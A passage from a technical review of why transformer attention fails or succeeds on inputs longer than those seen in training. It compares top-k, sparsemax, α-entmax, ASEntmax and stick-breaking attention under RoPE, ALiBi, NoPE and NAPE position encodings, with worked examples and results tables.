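The direct test is to record the target's rank as inputs grow. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) records this rank in language models of 345 million parameters trained on texts of about 8,000 tokens. The models divide the text into blocks, and each query reads a fixed number of them. Two designs, NSA and HiLS, use the same position encoding but score blocks differently.

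Attention in both NSA and HiLS stayed about as concentrated at 64,000 tokens as at 8,000. The entropy of the weights changed by 0.31 in NSA and 0.20 in HiLS, against 2.6 in a dense model. In the simplest retrieval task, however, NSA ranked the block with the answer among its top eight in 84% of cases at 8,000 tokens and 34% at 64,000, while HiLS did so in 97% and 98%. These figures are generous to both models because a case counts as a success if even one layer ranks the block that highly, but NSA may still have read blocks outside its top eight.

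The difference was already visible at the training length of 8,000 tokens, where HiLS ranked the right block first in 97% of cases and NSA in only 29%. A text of 64,000 tokens has eight times as many blocks. If the new blocks resemble the old ones, a block that ranked first at 8,000 tokens should rank roughly in the top eight at 64,000, so NSA's first-place share at the shorter length should predict its top-eight share at the longer one. On the three tasks, NSA's first-place shares were 29%, 32% and 26%, and its top-eight shares were 34%, 27% and 25%. The larger number of competing blocks therefore explains NSA's decline well, and the success of HiLS shows that a fixed budget can be enough when the ranking is good.

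A target block can also stay in the top k but no longer rank first. In a version of HiLS without position encoding, tested at 32,000 tokens on a task with many similar keys, the right block was in the top eight in 97.5% of cases but ranked first in only 39%. The model answered 16% of questions correctly, down from 91% at 8,000 tokens. A larger k would not help in such a case, because the target is already selected.

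With RoPE, the top-eight share on the simplest task fell from 97% to 32% when the text doubled to 16,000 tokens. Doubling the number of competitors cannot cause such a large drop when the ranking was nearly always right, so the scores must have changed. The sudden drop in top-k recall looks more like this case than like NSA's gradual decline, but Vasylenko and colleagues do not report the target's rank, so the resemblance is only suggestive.

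### Keys that get no gradient

Top-k attention ignores dropped keys during training as well, which Shen and colleagues say has two consequences. First, a dropped key gets no gradient from that query, so the model cannot learn that it should have selected the key. Second, training does less to push the scores of irrelevant keys far down, because a key's score no longer matters once it falls below the cutoff.

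Top-k discards little gradient signal in the worked example. With the simple loss used earlier, the gradient on a distractor's score equals that distractor's attention weight. At 64 tokens, dense softmax gives each distractor a weight of about 0.16%, and top-k sets this to zero for the distractors it drops. The missing gradient is a more serious problem early in training, when top-k may drop the target itself.

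Missing gradients seem to slow learning more than they limit it. *SAS* (2026) compares two versions of a model that selects blocks of text. In one, only the selected blocks supply a direct gradient during training, and in the other every block does. The first version starts out worse but gradually reaches comparable final performance across model sizes and budgets. If missing gradients were the main cause of poor accuracy on long inputs, restoring them during training should improve it, but this comparison doesn't isolate inputs longer than those in training.

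Shen and colleagues did test inputs longer than those used in training. Their method alternates between sparse and dense attention during training and adds a loss that penalises differences between the two outputs. With a budget of 256 tokens, it raised retrieval at 4,000 tokens from 68.8% to 81.6% compared with purely sparse training. At 16,000 tokens, twice the training length, it lowered retrieval from 14.4% to 5.8%. The method therefore improved retrieval only within the training length, and the added loss makes even that gain hard to attribute to the extra gradient alone. In smaller models, alternating without the added loss gave slightly worse results on short reasoning benchmarks than purely sparse training.

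*UNIQUE* (2026) replaces the hard cutoff during training with a soft one, placed halfway between the k-th score and the next. The gradient is strongest for items near this boundary, which widens the margin between selected and dropped items. In large models where a separate component chooses what to read, the gradient from the ordinary loss does not reach that component, so *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) trains it with its own loss. The small transformers in the length experiments have no such component, and the ordinary loss trains their selected keys.

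Dropped keys can't easily explain the results on recall. With k = 16, the query at the end of a 64-token input passes no gradient to three quarters of the tokens, compared with half for k = 32. Yet the two networks are equally accurate up to 256 tokens, and their accuracy declines almost identically on longer inputs.

### Errors that build up over layers

Each layer computes its queries and keys from the output of the layer below, so a wrong selection in one layer can cause more wrong selections in the layers above. If four layers each made the right selection 99% of the time, independently, all four would be right 96% of the time. For a recall answer of eight value tokens, the exact-match score would then be 72%.

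Shen and colleagues note that errors often compound when a cutoff is added to a model trained with dense attention. Training with the cutoff should reduce this problem, since the model learns to work with truncated inputs. But with 64 training tokens and k = 32, the truncation is mild. A low-level head that averages broadly would draw on about half of the visible tokens in training but only a sixteenth of them at 512 tokens, so the layers above would receive vectors unlike any in training. This conjecture could explain why recall fails so suddenly and why doubling k helps so little.

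Researchers could test this on the existing networks by switching a single layer to dense softmax at 512 tokens, keeping the cutoff in the others, and recording the target's rank in the head that looks up the key. If changing a lower layer restored the rank, the fault would be in that layer's output. A wrong answer even though the target already ranked high before the switch would place the fault in a later step. Neither Vasylenko and colleagues nor Santos and colleagues report such measurements.

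## Attention with a support that adapts to the scores

Top-k attention fixes in advance how many tokens a head can read, although the right number varies from query to query. Other methods fix a rule and let the scores determine the number. The simplest is sparsemax, which subtracts a threshold τ from every score and replaces negative results with zero:

pᵢ = max(0, zᵢ − τ)

The threshold is the one value that makes the weights sum to 1, so each query has its own.

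### A threshold worked out by hand

Suppose three tokens have scores of 2.0, 1.2 and 0.5. If only the first had a positive weight, τ would be 1.0, but the second score would also be above that threshold. If the first two have positive weights, 2.0 + 1.2 − 2τ = 1, so τ = 1.1. The third score is below this threshold, so the assumption holds and the weights are 0.9, 0.1 and 0. Softmax gives 0.60, 0.27 and 0.13.

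If we add a thousand more tokens that score 0.5, the sparsemax weights don't change, because the new scores are all below the threshold of 1.1. The first token's softmax weight, however, drops from 60% to 0.4%.

α-entmax extends sparsemax to a family of functions:

pᵢ = max(0, (α − 1)zᵢ − τ)^(1/(α − 1))

Setting α = 2 gives sparsemax, and letting α approach 1 gives softmax. Equivalently, α-entmax gives the weights that maximise the weighted average score plus a bonus for spreading the weight out. With softmax, the slope of this bonus is infinite where a token's weight is zero, so every token gets some weight. For α above 1 the slope is finite, so a token with a low enough score gets zero weight.

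The table applies four members of the family to the same scores.

| | Softmax | 4/3-entmax | 1.5-entmax | Sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token's weight, 3 tokens | 60% | 70% | 76% | 90% |
| First token's weight, 1,003 tokens | 0.4% | 21% | 59% | 90% |
| Limit as more tokens score 0.5 | 0% | 12.5% | 56% | 90% |
| Tokens with a positive weight, out of 1,003 | 1,003 | 1,003 | 1,003 | 2 |

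The 1.5-entmax column matters most for the length experiments, because Vasylenko and colleagues use α = 1.5 by default. In this example 1.5-entmax gives every token some weight, so it isn't sparse, but the first token keeps more than half of the total however many distractors we add.

That floor equals ((α − 1)Δ)^(1/(α − 1)), where Δ is the first token's lead over the distractors. It reaches 100% at a lead of 1 for sparsemax, 2 for 1.5-entmax and 3 for 4/3-entmax. Softmax needed a lead of 6.34 to keep 90% of the weight on the first token at 64 tokens, and 13.29 at 65,536.

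A larger α would sharpen attention further but make training harder. On Max Retrieval, accuracy at 4,096 items rises with α up to 16 and falls at 32 and 64. Vasylenko and colleagues attribute the drop to attention weights that collapse onto a single item, which leaves the network no gradient to learn from.

### What the theorems promise

Vasylenko and colleagues prove a non-vanishing lemma, which states that adding a token to the input never raises another token's weight. Under softmax the weight always falls, but for any α above 1 it stays the same if the new token scores at or below a cutoff of τ/(α − 1). In the three-token example the cutoff is 1.1 for sparsemax and about 0.25 for 1.5-entmax, which is why adding a thousand tokens at 0.5 left the sparsemax weights unchanged but lowered the 1.5-entmax weights.

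By the same lemma, a suitable new token can also reduce an old token's weight by any amount, even to zero. If a single token with a score of 3.0 is added to the original three, sparsemax gives it all the weight. The first token's weight falls from 90% to exactly zero, whereas softmax would leave it at 23%. Later layers can amplify the weak signal that remains under softmax, but sparsemax passes on no signal from the first token.

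Their second result bounds the entropy of the attention weights. If s tokens have positive weight, the entropy is at most log s, whereas the entropy of softmax weights with bounded scores approaches its maximum, log n, where n is the sequence length. So if the support grows no faster than n^β for some β below 1, the ratio of entropy to log n is at most β in the limit. If two of 65,536 tokens have positive weight, the ratio is at most 0.0625.

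This bound holds for any weights with s non-zero entries, including those of top-k attention. Its usefulness therefore depends on the support staying small, which the theorem assumes. If all scores are equal, α-entmax spreads its weight as evenly as softmax. The proof does not show that training will produce scores with a clear gap, or that a gap learned at 64 tokens will persist at 65,536.

A small entropy ratio also doesn't prevent the top token's weight from shrinking as the input grows. Suppose the scores are spread evenly over an interval of width 4. Under 1.5-entmax, the support then grows like n^(2/3), from about 15 tokens at n = 64 to about 1,500 at n = 65,536. The theorem applies with β = 2/3, but the top token's weight still falls from about 20% to 0.2%.

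The result on representational collapse is also an existence proof. Vasylenko and colleagues construct a long input in which the last token scores 0.5 and all others score 0. Sparsemax gives the last token about half the weight. If that token appears twice, the two copies together get all the weight, so the outputs for the two inputs stay about 0.35 apart at any length. With softmax, the outputs would converge as the inputs grow. The construction shows that α-entmax can avoid collapse, but a trained network need not resemble it.

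There is some direct evidence for over-squashing. Vasylenko and colleagues trained eight-layer transformers on 256-token sequences to copy a prefix after a separator, and measured the gradients that reached each layer. With α-entmax, the gradients were up to six times as large as with softmax, and the first layer attended to fewer than five tokens on average. Larger gradients should make long dependencies easier to learn, but they are little evidence of performance on inputs longer than those in training. Copying is also the task on which α-entmax compares worst with softmax at such lengths.

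### A radius that shrinks as the memory fills

When keys and queries are unit vectors, as in Memory Mosaics, a threshold on scores is also a limit on the distance between key and query. Suppose the dot products of three keys with the query are 1.0, 0.6 and 0.25. Dividing by a temperature θ of 0.5 gives the scores used above, 2.0, 1.2 and 0.5. The keys are at distances of 0, 0.89 and 1.22 from the query.

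The Epanechnikov kernel, which is standard in statistics, gives a key at distance u a weight proportional to 1 − u²/h² inside a radius h and zero outside. Santos and colleagues prove that sparsemax is kernel regression with this kernel and h = √(2 − 2θτ). Here τ is 1.1, so h is 0.95 and the third key lies outside this radius. The first two keys get weights of 1 and 0.11, which normalise to 0.9 and 0.1, as before.

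Raising 1 − u²/h² to a power r gives the rest of the family, with α = 1 + 1/r. The biweight kernel (r = 2) corresponds to 1.5-entmax and the triweight kernel (r = 3) to 4/3-entmax. A figure caption in the paper swaps these two. As r goes to infinity, the kernel becomes a Gaussian and the attention becomes softmax. Every kernel with a finite r is compact, meaning it is zero beyond some distance.

This correspondence is useful because it shows what determines the radius. In top-k attention the radius depends on a count, and in SSMax the kernel narrows according to length alone, but in α-entmax the radius depends on how the keys are distributed around the query. When the thousand distractors are added at a distance of 1.22, the radius of 1.5-entmax shrinks from 1.32 to 1.24, which still just includes them. The sparsemax radius stays at 0.95 because it was already too small to include them.

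Statisticians like the Epanechnikov kernel because it minimises a standard measure of error in estimating a density from samples. Fetching one stored value is a different problem, so this is a weak reason to expect sparsemax to do well on recall. The biological argument for compact kernels is also loose. In *Sparse Associative Memories Through the Lens of Compact Kernel Regression*, Santos, Gonçalves and colleagues cite sparse activity in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, as a sign that retrieval relies on a few well-separated memories, but this does not test the kernels.

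### Fixing the radius, or fixing a margin

An Epanechnikov kernel with a fixed radius gives normalised ReLU. With h = 1, it keeps only the keys whose dot product with the query is above 0.5. If the three largest dot products are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, every term is zero and the weights are 0/0, which is undefined. This can't happen with sparsemax, because its radius expands until the weights sum to 1.

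Santos and colleagues propose another way out, which they call ReLUmax. It measures each key against the best one. If sⱼ is the dot product of key j with the query and m is the largest of them, the weight is proportional to

max(0, b + (sⱼ − m)/h²)^r

where b is a positive constant, set to 1 in the experiments. The best key always contributes b^r, so the sum cannot be zero. The head keeps every key within a margin of bh² of the best. With r = 1, b = 1 and h² = 0.25, the three keys that broke normalised ReLU get weights of 0.625, 0.375 and 0.

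The number of keys that ReLUmax keeps adapts to the scores, but its margin is fixed. If the margin h² is 0.8, keys with scores of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.25 all fall inside it, and the first gets 64% of the weight. If a thousand more keys with scores of 0.25 are added, they also fall inside the margin, and the first key's weight drops to 1.6%, while sparsemax would still give it 90%. ReLUmax therefore avoids empty support, but its attention can still disperse when distractors lie within the margin.

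The test on invented languages separates the two problems to some extent, since it requires no extrapolation to longer inputs. With 1,000 training examples, normalised ReLU is 84.3% accurate, ReLUmax with r = 1 is 93.8%, dense softmax 93.9% and sparsemax 94.2%. With 40,000 examples, normalised ReLU reaches 93.3% and the other three all reach 95.4%. Any rule that always returns usable weights seems good enough here. Santos and colleagues do not report how often normalised ReLU had an empty support, so the fixed radius could be lowering its accuracy in some other way.

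### When a threshold discards too much

An attention head that gives zero weight to irrelevant tokens may also give zero weight to relevant ones. Vasylenko and colleagues raise this objection, and one of their lemmas shows how serious it is.

When k tokens share the top score and the others score lower by Δ, α-entmax gives the others zero weight once Δ is at least k^(−(α − 1))/(α − 1). For 1.5-entmax this threshold is 2/√k. With one target, k = 1, so a lead of 2 is enough to exclude any number of distractors. But the threshold shrinks as k grows, so a head that needs a broad average, perhaps to count tokens or work out a position, can lose tokens that score only slightly lower. If 63 tokens share the top score, the head drops any token that trails by about 0.25. With 4,095 it drops a token that trails by about 0.03, to which softmax would give 97% as much weight as each top-scoring token.

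Training at 64 tokens does not penalise small irregularities in such a head's scores. If a few tokens score 0.1 below the others, 1.5-entmax includes them in the average at 64 tokens but begins to leave them out at around 400.

Random scores lead to the same problem. If a head's scores are drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, 1.5-entmax keeps roughly 9 of 64 tokens and 21 of 4,096. The share it keeps falls from 14% to 0.5%, even though the task is the same.

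Adaptive-Scalable Entmax (ASEntmax) is Vasylenko and colleagues' reply. It multiplies the scores before applying the threshold:

ASEntmax(z) = α-entmax((δ + β(log n)^γ) z)

The constant δ is 1 in the experiments on artificial tasks. Each head computes β and γ from the query token's vector, using two extra sets of learned weights. One function keeps β positive, and another keeps γ between two fixed limits. A positive γ makes attention sharper as the input grows, and a negative γ makes it softer. With β = 0.24 and γ = 1, the multiplier rises from 2 at 64 tokens to 3 at 4,096. With β = 4.16 and γ = −1, it falls from 2 to 1.5 over the same range.

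The scaling uses a power of log n because the gap between the highest and lowest of n normally distributed scores grows roughly like √(log n). Setting δ = 0 and γ = −0.5 keeps this gap constant. This only slows excessive sparsification, although Vasylenko and colleagues say it prevents it. With this scaling applied relative to 64 tokens, the head in the example would keep about 38 of 4,096 tokens instead of 21. To keep a constant share of tokens, it would need a multiplier that shrinks like 1/√n, faster than any fixed power of log n.

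With δ = 1 and β positive, the multiplier also can't fall below 1. To soften attention on long inputs, a network has to learn smaller scores and a multiplier that starts high enough to fall. ASEntmax can do this to a moderate degree, but it can sharpen attention much more than it can soften it.

### Copying as the test

Copying a sequence tests whether letting the support adapt to the scores is enough for length generalisation. Vasylenko and colleagues trained two-layer networks on 20 million sequences of 32 to 64 tokens, drawn from 32 symbols, and tested them on sequences of up to 4,096 tokens. Each output token copies one input token, at a distance that is constant within a sequence but grows with the sequence's length.

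The table gives the exact-match percentage for the best run of each method. SEntmax and ASSMax are partial versions of ASEntmax. SEntmax learns one β and one γ per head, so its scaling depends on length but not on content. ASSMax applies the full adaptive scaling to softmax. Stick-breaking attention starts at the most recent token and gives each token a share of the remaining weight, which also supplies information about order.

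| Method | Position encoding | 64 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSMax | NAPE | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 99.6 | 99.3 | 95.8 |
| ASEntmax | NAPE | 100 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.4 | 96.3 | 86.6 |
| Softmax | NAPE | 100 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.4 | 96.1 | 85.5 |
| ASSMax | NAPE | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 97.5 | 91.1 | 72.8 |
| SEntmax | NAPE | 100 | 99.9 | 99.0 | 96.2 | 69.7 | 6.5 |
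| Stick-breaking | Built in | 100 | 100 | 99.6 | 98.8 | 48.6 | 0 |
| Top-k softmax, k = 32 | NAPE | 100 | 96.8 | 26.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Softmax | ALiBi | 100 | 99.8 | 98.8 | 98.3 | 93.9 | 26.8 |
| α-entmax | ALiBi | 100 | 96.6 | 14.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

With RoPE, no method copies any sequence of 256 tokens correctly. Without position encoding, none gets more than 56.3% right even at 64 tokens.

The table leaves out plain α-entmax with NAPE because its published copying figures are almost certainly a mistake. They are 99.0, 86.0, 28.5 and 0.2 at 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 tokens, and the same four numbers appear in the same order for reversal at 96, 128, 256 and 512 tokens. The reversal networks have six layers and different training data, so a coincidence is very unlikely. Most likely the reversal results were entered in the copying row, and the true copying results for this method are unknown.

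The ALiBi results don't have this error, and α-entmax fails there too. At 512 tokens, α-entmax with ALiBi copies 14.6% of sequences correctly, against 98.8% for softmax with ALiBi. This isn't a clean test of the objection, because the failure may come from ALiBi's distance penalty rather than from a threshold that discards too much based on content alone. Combined with α-entmax, the penalty makes a head ignore everything beyond a certain distance, and copying a 512-token sequence requires reading from about 512 tokens back.

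SEntmax and ASEntmax are a better comparison, because both use NAPE and the same threshold function. At 4,096 tokens, SEntmax scores 6.5% and ASEntmax 86.6%. The gap seems to come from letting the scaling depend on the query, although each score is from a single best run, chosen partly by its accuracy at 512 tokens.

On copying, ASEntmax learned negative values of γ in every head. Vasylenko and colleagues take this as confirmation that the task needs less sparse attention, and it fits the objection well. But SSMax, which makes attention sharper as inputs grow, gives the best result. These findings could both be explained if softmax needs sharpening because it loses weight to distractors on long inputs, while α-entmax needs softening because it drops tokens. That wouldn't explain why ASSMax, which can also sharpen softmax, does worse than softmax with no scaling.

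ASEntmax gains almost nothing over softmax here. The difference of 1.1 points is within the chance variation of a test on 1,000 sequences. SSMax has a larger lead, but all three networks are very accurate on individual tokens. If errors are independent, SSMax makes about one error per 95,000 tokens, and softmax and ASEntmax each make about one per 27,000. On this task, adaptive scaling makes up for the accuracy lost to the threshold, and exact zeros bring no visible benefit.

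These scores are consistent with the C-RASP result on copying arbitrary strings, because the test strings are random and the lookup shortcut described for reversal would work on most of them. At 4,096 tokens, over 99% of random sequences contain no repeated six-token combination. A six-token lookup could therefore account for all the scores in the table and still fail on a string made of one repeated phrase.

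## Position encoding as a rival explanation

With RoPE, none of the copying networks succeeded at 256 tokens, whichever function turned their scores into weights, so the failure probably has another cause. Longer inputs contain positions and distances that were absent from training, and these may distort the scores themselves. If so, sharper attention would not help, because the head would concentrate its weight on the wrong token.

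Lin, Yao and colleagues (2025) write in *How Do Position Encodings Affect Length Generalization?* that most studies treat position encoding as the key to length generalisation. Golowich and colleagues describe the obstacle as a mismatch in which tokens in long test sequences have position numbers that they never had in training.

### How each encoding strains

The clearest case is absolute position encoding, an older method that learns a separate vector for each position. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences of up to 16 tokens to output the token three places earlier. At 48 tokens, the networks with RoPE were still 100% accurate, while those with learned position vectors were 37% accurate. A network would score roughly 37% if it were right at the 16 positions seen in training, a third of the total, and guessed at the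 rest.

RoPE makes scores depend on distance instead of absolute position, but long inputs contain new distances too. RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair at its own speed. With the usual settings, the fastest pair turns by 1 radian per token and completes about ten full turns within 64 tokens, so training on inputs of that length covers every angle. A pair in the middle of the range turns by 0.01 radians per token. Within 64 tokens it never turns by more than 36°, and a matching query and key keep at least 80% of that pair's contribution to the score. At a distance of 256 tokens the angle is 147°, and the pair lowers the score of a matching query and key.

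Vasylenko and colleagues slow some of these rotations with a scaling method from the Llama 3 language models. They chose the scaling factor on Flip-Flop, a task in which the network must recall the last bit it was told to store. At 256 tokens, softmax scores 54.4% without scaling, 72.6% with a factor of 8, 97.3% with 16 and 71.6% with 32. They also used 16 on the other tasks, so RoPE might do somewhat better there if the factor were tuned for each task.

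ALiBi uses no angles, but it limits how far back a head can attend. In the original design, the head with the weakest penalty subtracts 1/256 from a token's attention score for each position of distance. The penalty is 2 at 512 positions and 16 at 4,096, where it divides the token's softmax weight by about nine million.

A network without position encoding has to build its own position signal. For example, a head that spreads its attention evenly gives the start token a weight of 1/i at position i. This weight is different at every position, but moving one position along changes it by about 1.6% at position 64 and 0.2% at position 512, so neighbouring positions become harder to tell apart later in the sequence.

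### Naming the token two places earlier

In an ordinary length test, the token the network must find gets farther away as the sequence gets longer. In Vasylenko and colleagues' 2Back task, that distance stays fixed because the network must name the token two places earlier at every position. With 16 symbols, guessing is right about 6% of the time. The table shows the percentage of tokens that softmax networks get right.

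| Encoding | 64 tokens | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoPE | 99.9 | 83.2 | 51.4 | 30.1 | 18.5 | 9.7 |
| RoPE | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.3 | 81.4 | 41.1 |
| NAPE | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Because of the causal mask, the answer at position 100 is the same whether the sequence ends at 128 tokens or at 4,096. Up to 1,024 tokens, each length in the table is double the one before, so the accuracy on the added half is twice the new score, minus the old score. For NoPE, this accuracy is 66% at positions 65 to 128, 20% at positions 129 to 256, 9% at positions 257 to 512, and close to chance after that.

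The attention maps are consistent with this. Up to 64 tokens, the NoPE network has learned to attend a fixed distance back, but at 512 tokens its attention spreads unevenly over many positions. Changing the attention function hardly helps, since the best NoPE score at 4,096 tokens is 11.5%.

Rounding may be part of the reason. The networks compute in bfloat16, where 1/i and 1/(i + 1) start to round to the same number around position 180. But accuracy falls well before that, and nobody has shown that these networks store positions as 1/i.

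RoPE does much better on 2Back because the relevant distance is always two tokens, which the model has seen in training. Its eventual decline must come from the other tokens, which become more numerous and have rotation angles not seen in training. Dispersion seems to be involved, since SSMax raises the RoPE score at 4,096 tokens from 41.1% to 69.0%.

NAPE's perfect score is also related to dispersion, which ALiBi heads avoid by giving distant tokens almost no weight. On local tasks like this one, ALiBi prevents dispersion much as α-entmax does by cutting off low scores. Since a change of encoding can also prevent dispersion, the two explanations are harder to separate than they look.

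### Softmax with four encodings

The next table compares position encodings on the three main tasks, using softmax throughout. All of these networks score at least 99.9% at 64 tokens. The figures are exact-match percentages for the best run.

| Encoding | Recall, 128 tokens | Recall, 4,096 | Reversal, 96 | Sorting, 128 | Sorting, 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 3.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NoPE | 30.6 | 0 | 0 | 97.6 | 46.6 |
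| ALiBi | 100 | 77.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NAPE | 100 | 97.8 | 36.0 | 0 | 0 |

Depending on the position encoding, a model trained on recall can fail at twice the training length or succeed at 64 times that length. The 2Back results suggest why. The recall algorithm has to copy over a short fixed distance, to store each key with its value, and then find a matching key anywhere in the input. With NoPE, the model loses the ability to copy soon after 64 tokens. With RoPE, it can still copy but probably can't find the match, because the matching key is at a rotation angle it didn't see in training. NAPE uses ALiBi heads for the local copying and NoPE heads for the distant match.

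The Flip-Flop results support the rival explanation even more strongly. Softmax with ALiBi, without any sparsity or scaling, is still 99.7% accurate at about 32,000 tokens, roughly 500 times the training length.

Other studies rank the encodings differently. *Distance generalization in transformers* (2026) cites an earlier finding that using no position encoding (NoPE) is best for length generalisation. On the algorithmic tasks in *Parallelizable Neural Turing Machines* (2026), ALiBi was usually the most accurate, followed closely by FIRE, which learns how much to adjust each attention score for distance. NoPE was competitive on only one task, and RoPE generalised poorly. These results need not conflict, because Altabaa and colleagues found that different tasks need different encodings.

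### Why sorting may do better without positions

The order of the input doesn't affect the answer in sorting, so a position signal can only hurt. ALiBi makes it harder to count copies of a symbol because it gives less weight to those further back. Even with a slope of 1/256, a copy 64 positions further back gets 22% less weight, and one 256 positions further back gets 63% less. A network can learn to correct for this at the lengths it has seen, but the correction will be wrong at others.

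This doesn't fully explain NAPE's score of zero. Half of its heads have no position encoding, and the NoPE results show that such heads can sort 128 tokens, so suitable weights should exist, but training does not find them. Perhaps the ALiBi heads help at 64 tokens and the network comes to rely on them.

Removing position encoding does not guarantee length generalisation. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained two-layer networks without position encoding to sort 16 distinct numbers. The networks they compared differed only in their initial weights, and all sorted perfectly at that length. On longer inputs, some remained almost perfect and others failed. The successful networks used both attention layers to pick the next number. In the others, removing the second attention layer did not affect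 accuracy at the training length.

The networks that failed had trouble with numbers close in value. If the numbers run from 1 to 512 and the input contains 32 of them, the next higher number after a given one is also in the input about 6% of the time, compared with half the time when the input contains 256. Long inputs therefore contain many consecutive numbers, which rarely occur in training. The same networks failed on runs of consecutive numbers even in short inputs, where every position had appeared in training.

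Neither the encoding nor the attention function can explain a difference between runs that share both, but concentrated attention may still matter. At the training length, only about 1.5 tokens on average each received more than 4% of the weight in the attention layers of the successful networks, compared with 3.6 in the first layer of the others. Softmax networks can evidently learn fairly sharp attention on their own from a suitable starting point.

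Gatmiry and colleagues say that models must omit position encodings to achieve length generalisation on algorithmic tasks. However, their argument concerns absolute position encodings, and the recall results with ALiBi and NAPE contradict the general claim.

Lin and colleagues found that position encodings can help even when order is irrelevant. They trained networks to infer a function, such as a linear function of 20 variables, from up to 40 examples. Without position encoding, errors began to rise at about twice the training length, while networks with ALiBi or FIRE were the most stable. The networks without position encoding spread their attention evenly over all the examples, while those with ALiBi concentrated on recent ones. Concentrating on recent examples is sensible here because 20 are enough to determine the function, but sorting requires every token.

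### ALiBi with entmax gives a hard cutoff

Softmax only fades the distant tokens that ALiBi penalises, whereas α-entmax can drop them entirely. Vasylenko and colleagues prove that a head with slope m ignores every token further back than

d = ⌊(z_max − z_min + 1/(α − 1)) / m + 1⌋

where z_max and z_min are the limits of the scores before the penalty and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.

Suppose α is 1.5, the scores lie between 0 and 6, and the slope is 1/4. The current token has no penalty, so the highest score after penalties is at least 0. Because no weight can exceed 1, the cutoff for a positive weight is at most 2 below the highest score, and so at least −2. A token d places back scores at most 6 − d/4, which reaches −2 at d = 32. The formula gives 33 because it includes one position to spare.

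| Slope | Furthest token that can get weight |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9 places back |
| 1/4 | 33 |
| 1/8 | 65 |
| 1/256 | 2,049 |

These are upper limits, and a strong nearby match can reduce them. A head can extend its reach by learning a wider spread of scores, but training on 64 tokens creates little pressure to learn one wide enough to reach back thousands of positions. On recall at 4,096 tokens, α-entmax with ALiBi scores 1.1%, against 77.8% for softmax with ALiBi. NAPE avoids most of this problem by leaving half the heads without a penalty.

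In Memory Mosaics, Santos and colleagues added ALiBi to an Epanechnikov kernel, the kernel behind sparsemax. Mean recall accuracy fell from 100% to 77% at the training length of 64 tokens, and from 31% to 11% at 4,096 tokens. The keys and queries are unit vectors, so at a given temperature the network can't widen the range of its scores to reach more distant tokens. The keys also already encode some local order, so ALiBi may have added little useful information. The size of the drop is uncertain because mean accuracy with ALiBi is higher at 512 tokens (85%) than at 64, which suggests erratic runs or an error in the table.

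### Stick-breaking attention

Stick-breaking attention needs no separate position encoding. It gives each token a share of the weight left over by more recent tokens. Vasylenko and colleagues describe it as a form of ALiBi whose slopes depend on the content.

Suppose the matching token takes 90% of the remaining weight and each irrelevant token takes 0.1%. The match gets 86% of the total weight with 50 irrelevant tokens in between, but only 0.6% with 5,000. This limits the reach, but the network can extend it by learning to give irrelevant tokens smaller shares.

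On recall, stick-breaking scores 94.6% at 4,096 tokens, close to softmax with NAPE. At about 16,000 tokens it scores only 12.4%, while softmax with NAPE still scores 80.2%. Stick-breaking reverses 99.1% of sequences at 128 tokens, where softmax scores zero with every encoding, but it reverses none at 256 tokens. On sorting at 128 tokens, it scores 36.5%, far below softmax with no position signal.

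### Changing the position numbers

Another remedy keeps the encoding but changes the position numbers fed into it. Positional skip-wise training, or PoSE, splits each training sequence in two and gives each part consecutive position numbers from a random starting point. For example, the first 20 tokens of a 64-token sequence might get the numbers 100 to 119 and the other 44 the numbers 320 to 363. This trains the network on large positions and distances using only short sequences.

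This would test the two explanations well, because the number of tokens competing for weight stays at 64. If a RoPE network trained this way could now handle recall at 512 tokens, unfamiliar positions would have been the main problem. If it still failed, dispersion or another effect of having more tokens would be more likely. Neither Vasylenko and colleagues nor Santos and colleagues include this comparison.

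Position coupling, described earlier, goes further by giving matching tokens the same numeric label. In reversal, each output token after the first then copies an input token labelled one lower than the token just written, so a network with RoPE could use the same rotation at every length. Golowich and colleagues note that coupling has let transformers add numbers many times longer than those in training.

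However, someone has to supply the position numbers. For reversal, they follow from the length of the input. For recall and sorting, the matching token depends on the content, so numbering the output correctly would mean solving much of the task in advance. Golowich and colleagues propose Predictive Position Coupling, in which the network learns to predict the position numbers as well as the tokens. They report significant length generalisation on tasks where the numbers depend on the input.

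### What is left for sparsity to explain

Vasylenko and colleagues conclude from their main comparison that attention sparsity is a critical factor for length generalisation. Every network in that comparison uses NAPE, except for top-k on sorting, and the conclusion looks weaker with other position encodings.

On recall, every attention function gets fewer than 5% of sequences right at 256 tokens with RoPE or NoPE, but with NAPE, ordinary softmax gets 97.8% right at 4,096 tokens. A suitable encoding is therefore the first requirement. ASEntmax has a large advantage over softmax only at much greater lengths, such as 65,536 tokens, where it gets 95.3% right and softmax gets 3.0%.

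On sorting at 128 tokens, α-entmax beats softmax by 99 points with NAPE but by only 2 points without position encoding. So most of the apparent benefit of sparsity comes from undoing harm the encoding caused.

Reversal is the best evidence that sparse attention helps length generalisation. At 96 tokens, α-entmax beats softmax by at least 60 points with NoPE, ALiBi and NAPE, so the benefit does not depend on one favourable encoding. But at 128 tokens, stick-breaking attention does as well as the better sparse methods, even though it gives no token a weight of exactly zero. Sparsity is one good way to keep attention concentrated, and how much it helps depends on the position signal and the task.

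## Whether the results carry over to language models

Most of the networks described so far have at most 10 million parameters and learned a single artificial task. Vasylenko and colleagues nevertheless conclude that repairing the mathematical limits of attention offers a direct path to robust generalisation on long contexts. Spelled out, the inference from the artificial tasks to language models runs roughly like this:

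1. Dispersion makes softmax fail on long recall inputs, and it also limits language models on long texts.
2. Differences between attention functions in small networks persist in large ones.
3. Using a long text mostly means finding a few relevant tokens among many irrelevant ones.
4. Therefore, an attention function that does best on long recall inputs should also do best in language models on long texts.

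### Four language models trained on short contexts

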